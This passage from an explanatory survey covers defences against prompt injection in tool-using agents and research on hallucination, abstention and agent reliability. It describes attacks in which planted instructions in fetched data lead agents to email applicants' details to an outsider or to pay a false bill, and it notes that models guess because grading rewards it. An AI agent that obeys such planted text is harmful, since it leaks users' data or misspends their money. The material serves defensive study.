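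Nakayama's CapLite is stricter. Before reading any tool results, the model commits to every change it will make, and the program allows a change only if the user's request states whom or what it affects. No attack succeeded in 13,935 attempts on AgentDojo. CapLite used 18% as many tokens as CaMeL and solved about the same share of tasks under attack, 29.0% compared with CaMeL's 27.2%. But the rule would presumably block the email to Bob, because his address is in the notes, not the user's request.

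### Leaks in the tracking

CaMeL's guarantee about data holds only where the software tracks that data. Garby and colleagues found several gaps in CaMeL's interpreter. In one, a program starts with a flag set to true and changes it to false if an account balance is low. When the balance is low, CaMeL labels the flag secret because the change depends on secret data. When the balance is high, that line never runs, so the flag keeps its public label even though its value reveals that the balance is high. The planner writes the program without seeing untrusted text, so an attacker could exploit this gap only if the planner produced such code from the user's request.

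The researchers wrote their own interpreter in Lean and proved that it tracks labels correctly, including in cases like this one. FIDES deliberately doesn't track such indirect leaks. To block them all, it would have to forbid almost every public action after the agent had read anything private.

Labels can also disappear when one agent passes work to another. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL. A user asked the system to summarise job applicants and send the summary to a colleague on Slack. The first agent fetched the data, which contained a planted instruction. A coordinating agent summarised the data and put the summary into its request to a third agent, which handled messages. That agent's planner treated the whole request as coming from a trusted user, so it followed the planted instruction and added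 a step that emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

To fix this, the researchers send untrusted data between agents through a separate channel that planners can't read. On their benchmark, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and none with the separate channel. The separate channel reduced the number of tasks solved, but only modestly for the strongest models.

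### False facts, wrong summaries and bad plans

Even perfect tracking wouldn't show whether a document is true. One AgentDojo task asks the agent to pay a bill as a text file instructs, and the attack replaces the file's contents with a false payment request. Only two of 1,296 attacks succeeded against Garby and colleagues' own agent, both on this task. The same attack had succeeded against CaMeL in its original evaluation, and CaMeL's designers consider this attack outside what the system is meant to prevent. A policy could forbid all payments based on files, but then the agent couldn't pay the real bill either.

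Summaries have the same weakness. If a user asks for a summary of three emails, text in one of them can make the quarantined model leave out the others or return nothing. The summary still goes to the right person through the planned steps. Like any language model, the quarantined model can also write a wrong summary without an attack.

The planner can make mistakes too. It might choose the notes from the wrong meeting and send Bob a document he never requested. With the policy checks off, two of the successful attacks on CaMeL came from a bad plan. The user had asked the agent to follow a file's instructions precisely, so the planner wrote a loop that read each instruction and called whichever tool it named. As a result, the file's contents determined the agent's actions.

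Someone also has to write and update the policy. If a company trusts every address on its own domain, CaMeL will let a salary spreadsheet go to the wrong colleague. A policy that accepts only addresses the user typed would prevent this but interrupt many legitimate tasks.

### Labels that a model has to assign

Code can often determine where data came from. A mail server can authenticate a sender's address, and a calendar lists who is attending an event. It's much harder for code to determine whether a sentence is private. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that resolves conflicts in a user's calendar. The user adds a sensitive medical appointment that clashes with a meeting. The agent moves the meeting and emails a colleague, revealing what the appointment is for.

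Doshi and colleagues propose treating the details of every calendar event as private to its attendees, unless the user decides otherwise. Code can apply this rule using the attendee list, without interpreting the event's title. A model checking each email for sensitive details, by contrast, may not recognise that an appointment's title is sensitive. The rule may also block harmless details, such as the fact that the user is at a conference.

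The researchers also want MCP tools to declare whether their data is confidential, whether it is trusted and what the tool can do. If a tool marked a value as "unsure", the program would ask the user. These labels would be mandatory, unlike MCP's current hints, but a server could still supply false ones. So far the team has checked the idea in a formal model, not in a working agent.

Some labels can only come from a classifier that gives a probability. In *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026) show why it can be unsafe to turn each probability into a yes or no. In their example, an agent is about to send an outside service some text based on two messages. A classifier gives the first message a 45% chance of containing protected information and the second a 25% chance. With a threshold of 50%, both messages count as harmless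 and the agent sends the text.

But the policy is broken if either message is sensitive, and the chance of that depends on how the two are related:

| Relationship between the messages | Chance that at least one is sensitive |
|---|---|
| The second is sensitive only when the first is | 45% |
| Independent | 1 − 0.55 × 0.75 = 59% |
| Never both sensitive | 45% + 25% = 70% |

The researchers' program calculates an upper limit on the risk, here 70%, without assuming that the messages are independent. It blocks the action if the limit exceeds the threshold. For long tasks the exact limit takes too long to compute, so the program uses a faster estimate that may overstate the risk but never understates it. It will therefore block some safe actions.

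The upper limit on risk can grow quickly over a long task. Suppose a tool for removing private details makes no mistakes in 100 trials. By the standard statistical method the researchers use, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. If an agent sends out 20 documents processed by the tool, the upper limit on the chance of at least one leak is about 59%.

The calculation also assumes that an attacker can't change the classifier's error rate. Solko-Breslin and colleagues suggest this is justified if the classifier reads only trusted text or can withstand deliberate rewording, but they don't test the assumption. A classifier that misses 3% of ordinary documents may miss far more when an attacker chooses the wording. Costa and colleagues raise a similar concern about using a prompt-injection detector to relabel documents as trusted. If an attacker's document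 gets past the detector, FIDES will treat the instructions in it as trusted.

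## Why the model itself keeps making errors

A prompt-injection detector sorts documents into two classes and sometimes misclassifies one. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) proved in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that a language model's false statements are connected to this kind of error.

Their theorem concerns *pretraining*, the first of two stages of training, in which a model learns to predict the text in a huge collection. This produces a *base model*, which *post-training* then turns into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions. The theorem assumes that the training text contains no errors, so bad data can't explain the result.

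### From writing text to judging it

Suppose the plausible texts a model might write consist of V valid texts and E errors, and a judge is tested on labeling such texts as valid or not. Half of the test items are valid texts, drawn as often as they occur in the training data, and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can act as the judge, because it already gives every text a probability. It labels a text valid if that probability is above 1/E.

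The theorem is

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − V/E − δ

- err is the probability that a text the model writes is an error.
- err_iiv is the share of test items that the model labels wrongly when it acts as the judge ("iiv" stands for "is it valid").
- V/E is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right.
- δ compares two shares: how much of the model's own output has a probability above 1/E, and how much of the training text does. It is the difference between them.

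The factor of two comes from the two ways a judge can make a mistake. If the judge accepts an error, the model must write that error with probability above 1/E, while the error makes up only 1/(2E) of the test. The model therefore writes such errors at least twice as often as they appear in the test.

If the judge rejects valid texts, the training data contain texts to which the model gives a low probability. A model that matches its training data writes low-probability texts as often as they occur there, give or take δ. But it gives each rejected valid text a probability of at most 1/E, so these texts make up at most V/E of all its output, and the rest of its low-probability output is errors.

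For example, suppose a person's birthday is missing from the training data and a base model gives all 365 dates the same probability. One date is right and 364 are wrong, so the threshold is 1/364. Every date has a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold, so the judge rejects them all. This includes the right date, which makes up half of the test, so err_iiv is 1/2. No date is above the threshold, so δ is 0. The theorem gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.73%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, which also rounds to 99.73%.

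### Birthdays that appear once

Base models learn the birthdays of famous people, so the error rate depends on how many birthdays are missing from the training data. Alan Turing devised a way to use the share of items that appear exactly once to estimate how many are missing. If a collection has 1,000 statements of birthdays and 200 of them are about people who appear only once, about 200 of the next 1,000 statements from the same source will be about people who aren't in the collection. A model that guesses those dates will get about 199 of them wrong.

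This is the basis of the paper's best-known example. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The exact theorem subtracts some further terms:

err ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here, s is the share of facts that appear once, N is the number of training examples, and E is now the number of wrong answers to each question, which is 364 for a birthday. The inequality holds with at least 99% probability. If s is 20% and δ is 0, it guarantees an error rate of at least 18.9% for a billion examples but only 7.7% for a million, so "at least 20%" is an approximation for very large collections.

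Country capitals appear many times in the training data, so the theorem sets no useful minimum error rate for them, and models rarely get them wrong. Book and article references also tend to appear repeatedly, yet models have often invented them. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would.

Some models also make errors because they represent a problem badly. When researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 each time. The model receives the word as tokens such as "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K", not as letters. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, spelled the word out and found the one D.

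### A model that says "I don't know"

A program that always replies "I don't know" makes no false statements. This is consistent with the theorem because δ is large for such a program. In the example with the missing birthday, the program puts all its probability on a reply that never appears in the training data, so δ is 1 and the minimum error rate falls to zero. A model can avoid errors only if it stops matching its training text in this way.

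Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. They give the example of a simple program that never hallucinates because it looks up answers to a fixed set of questions in a database, uses a calculator for sums and otherwise says "I don't know". OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, adds that no model will ever answer every question correctly, because some questions have no available answer.

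Commercial agents use models that have had post-training, which can make their output less like the training text. The theorem therefore sets no minimum error rate for these models, and their errors need a different explanation.

### Exams that reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues blame these errors on the way developers test models. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can only raise the score. Of ten popular benchmarks they reviewed, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

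*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a version of the paper revised for *Nature*, adds evidence on this point. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini. But it got more than three quarters of the questions wrong, while GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer.

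They propose stating a penalty in each question. If a model should answer only when it is more than t likely to be right, a wrong answer should cost t/(1 − t) points. The expected score from answering with a probability p of being right is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. For a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer costs three points.

The researchers also tried to reduce errors in four models from late 2025 by having each model answer every question twice and decline if it judged the two answers inconsistent. For Gemini 3 Pro, the reported scores imply that this check cut wrong answers from about 28% to 9% of questions. Right answers also fell, from 71% to 61%, so an ordinary leaderboard would rank the model lower with the check than without it. When the prompt stated a penalty of three or nine points for each wrong answer, all four models scored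 below zero without the check, so they would have done better by declining every question.

Guessing is provably the best strategy under right-or-wrong grading. Such grading is a plausible reason that hallucinations persist, since developers choose between models partly by these scores, but the proof doesn't establish this. The experiment changed the prompts and the scoring but not the training, so it can't show that new benchmarks would lead to models that guess less.

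### Whether a model can tell that it doesn't know

A model can decline to answer at the right moments only if some internal signal distinguishes questions it can answer from those it can't. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for such a signal in ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Before each model wrote its first token, they compared its strongest tendency to begin an answer with its strongest tendency to begin a phrase such as "I don't know".

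For a randomly chosen pair of one answerable and one unanswerable question, this measure ranked the two correctly 81% of the time on average. Yet the models still leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions. Inside the networks, the parts that favoured answering acted in earlier layers, while the parts that favoured declining acted later and were often too weak to reverse the decision. A small program trained on the activity of those parts made the right choice 12.2 percentage points more often than the models did.

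Nguyen and colleagues call this a failure of control rather than of knowledge. That fits part of the evidence, but the signal ranks 19% of pairs wrongly, so some knowledge is also missing. Their models were small, and larger ones may differ.

Developers can also ask the model to rate its own confidence. In *When Should LLMs Abstain?*, Şenol (2026) had eleven models list the facts they needed for a question, score their confidence in each, and answer only if the average was at least 0.9. On 817 multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions, wrong answers fell from 13.1% to 8.9%, and the models still answered 87.6% of the questions.

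Right answers also fell, from 86.9% to about 78.6% of all questions. The models lost about two right answers for each wrong one they avoided, which is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more than twice as much harm as a right answer does good. A shop might accept that trade-off for a question about a $500 refund but not for one about opening hours. The method also takes three model calls per question instead of one.

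### Errors with the facts in front of the model

An agent with tools doesn't have to remember a customer's order, because the program can fetch the record. This removes the kind of gap in the birthday example, provided that the search finds the right record and the record is correct. Kalai and colleagues point out that the incentive to guess remains if the search fails, and that searching may not help with miscalculations such as miscounted letters.

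The model also has to read the record, draw a conclusion and choose an action. Experiments show that models get these steps wrong. The legal research tools, for instance, sometimes retrieved the right case but reported the opposite of what the court had held. No theorem here sets a minimum error rate for these steps.

Simple puzzles separate such mistakes from those caused by missing knowledge. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that mostly require careful reading, looking or counting. In one, the model sees a picture of coffee mugs and must count those in front that have no steam. The prompts come in 136 families of four, which differ in details such as names or layout but require the same skill. Each model tried every prompt six times without tools.

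The researchers used these tries to estimate how often a model would be right under stricter and looser requirements:

| Model | One try | At least one of four tries | All four tries | All 16 tries in a family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 85.4% | 60.9% | 25.6% |

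The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to get all 16 tries in a family right. Small gaps between models also widened. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on a single try and by 29.4 points over a whole family.

A model that failed one prompt in a family usually solved the other three, so it rarely lacked the skill altogether. In one spatial-reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same prompt but made few mistakes on the rest.

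About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading an image. In 8%, the model mishandled the text, either by solving a familiar version of a puzzle and ignoring a changed detail or by accepting a false premise. The smaller models sometimes worked out the right result step by step and then wrote a different final answer. A refund agent could make the same kind of mistake by reading a $40 price correctly and then requesting $45.

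These rates don't apply to everyday questions, because the researchers kept only prompts that had made at least one earlier model fail. That selection doesn't fully explain the errors, since 16 of the 18 tested models came out after the prompts were chosen. Individual human testers were right 90.8% of the time on the original prompt of each family, but the researchers didn't measure how consistent people are over 16 tries.

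### The same wrong answer every time

Almost all of GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were repeatable. The model solved 97.5% of the prompts on all four tries, failed 2.1% on all four, and had mixed results on only about 0.4%. Making the model perfectly consistent or taking a vote among its answers would not fix the prompts it failed every time. Averaged over all 18 models, about half of the shortfall over whole families came from prompts that a model failed on all six tries.

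A model can also give different outputs for the same prompt, even at a temperature of zero, with no random sampling. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists several reasons.

Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. Suppose a machine keeps three digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which it rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. But if it adds the two 0.4s first, it gets 0.8, and adding 100 gives 100.8, which it rounds to 101. A language model performs billions of additions, and their order can depend on how the chip schedules the work and how many other users' requests the server is handling.

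The resulting differences are tiny, but they can reverse the ranking of two tokens that are almost equally probable. Once one token differs, the model continues from a different text, and an agent may then call a different tool.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models as agents, running each task five times. They used 165 general tasks that involved browsing and handling files, and 26 airline tasks from the first version of Sierra's benchmark, excluding airline tasks with known faults. They set the temperature to zero where they could, but most reasoning models don't allow this, so some of the variation they recorded came from ordinary sampling.

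They defined twelve measures in four groups:

| Group | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, steps and cost |
| Robustness | Whether success survives tool failures, changed data formats and reworded requests |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success |
| Safety | How often it breaks rules and how much harm results |

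Over 24 months of model releases, the agents' combined reliability score rose only slightly. Agents coped well with failed tools but often did worse when someone reworded the request. Newer models' confidence estimates were more accurate, and these models broke fewer rules. The most common violation on the airline tasks was a wrong charge or refund.

Agents may have improved more than the small rise in the combined score suggests, because outcome consistency can fall as an agent succeeds more often. If an agent succeeds in a share p of its runs on a task, its outcome consistency is (2p − 1)². An agent that fails all five runs scores 1, the same as one that succeeds in all five. If it improves from no successes to four out of five, its score drops to 0.36. A shop would still prefer the agent that succeeds four times out of five to one that always fails, especially if the failure can be detected.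 Rabanser and colleagues deliberately separated reliability from accuracy, so a buyer has to look at both.

### Inevitable errors and rare ones

Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) make a stronger claim than Kalai and colleagues. In *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, they argue that every possible language model must hallucinate, however its developers train it. Their main proof lists all models and all questions. It then defines the right answer to the first question as something other than the first model's reply, the right answer to the second as something other than the second model's, and so on, so every model is wrong at least once.

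In the proof, the correct answers are defined to contradict the models' answers. This shows that no model can be right in every conceivable world, but not that a particular model must be wrong about refunds or birthdays in the actual world. A second proof uses Turing's result that no program can always determine whether another program will eventually stop. In this proof, Mohsin and colleagues allow the model to answer only yes or no. If it could also answer "I don't know", it could avoid false answers.

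Mohsin and colleagues also claim that each model fails on infinitely many questions, but their proof guarantees only one failure per model. It assigns question k to the model numbered k mod (k + 1), which is always k, so each model is assigned only one question.

In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) prove their own version of the claim about infinitely many failures and argue that the result has little practical importance. Infinitely many questions can together have a tiny probability of being asked. Suppose people ask question 1 half of the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time, and so on. A model that fails on every question from number 21 onwards has infinitely many failures, but those questions make up less than one in a million of the questions people ask.

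Suzuki and colleagues then prove that a training method can bring the probability of a hallucination as close to zero as anyone wants. The method memorises the answers in its training data. It needs flawless answers, training questions that come from the same distribution as users' questions, and an enormous amount of data: more than 10³⁰ examples, by their formula, for questions of up to 20 characters in a 27-character alphabet. They present the method to rebut the claim that hallucination is inevitable, not for practical use.

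The two theorems are compatible because Kalai and colleagues describe a model that has to guess about facts missing from its data, while Suzuki and colleagues assume so much data that users almost never ask about a missing fact. Neither result gives the error rate of a real agent, so anyone who claims that an agent's errors are rare enough to accept has to measure them.

### How many tests a rare failure needs

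If an agent fails with probability q on each trial and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − q)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives q ≈ 3/n

After n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, so the true rate could still be 0.1% after 3,000 such trials. A single failure in n trials raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

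Suppose the shop pays 10,000 refunds a month and can accept one wrong refund a month. To support the claim that its agent is this reliable, the shop needs about 30,000 refunds in a row without an error, which would take three months with a person checking each one.

Rabanser and colleagues cite much stricter targets from other industries. The highest level of one safety standard requires a probability of dangerous failure below 1 in 100,000. Demonstrating this by testing alone would take 300,000 trials without a failure. US aviation regulators aim for at most one catastrophic error in a billion flight hours. Engineers can't test an aircraft for the three billion hours needed to demonstrate this, so they also analyse how each part can fail.

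The calculation works only if the trials resemble real use. Running 100 tasks 100 times each does not count as 10,000 independent trials, because a model may fail the same task every time. Tests with polite customers are weak evidence of how the model handles customers who try different wordings until one works. A new version of the model, or a change to its instructions or tools, can alter the failure rate, so the old trials may no longer apply. The checker also has to detect failures, and a refund to the wrong customer may look normal until someone complains.

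Even a perfect score on *Humanity's First Exam* would be weak evidence that the model rarely fails. With 136 families, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 3/136, so the model could still fail about 2.2% of similar families.
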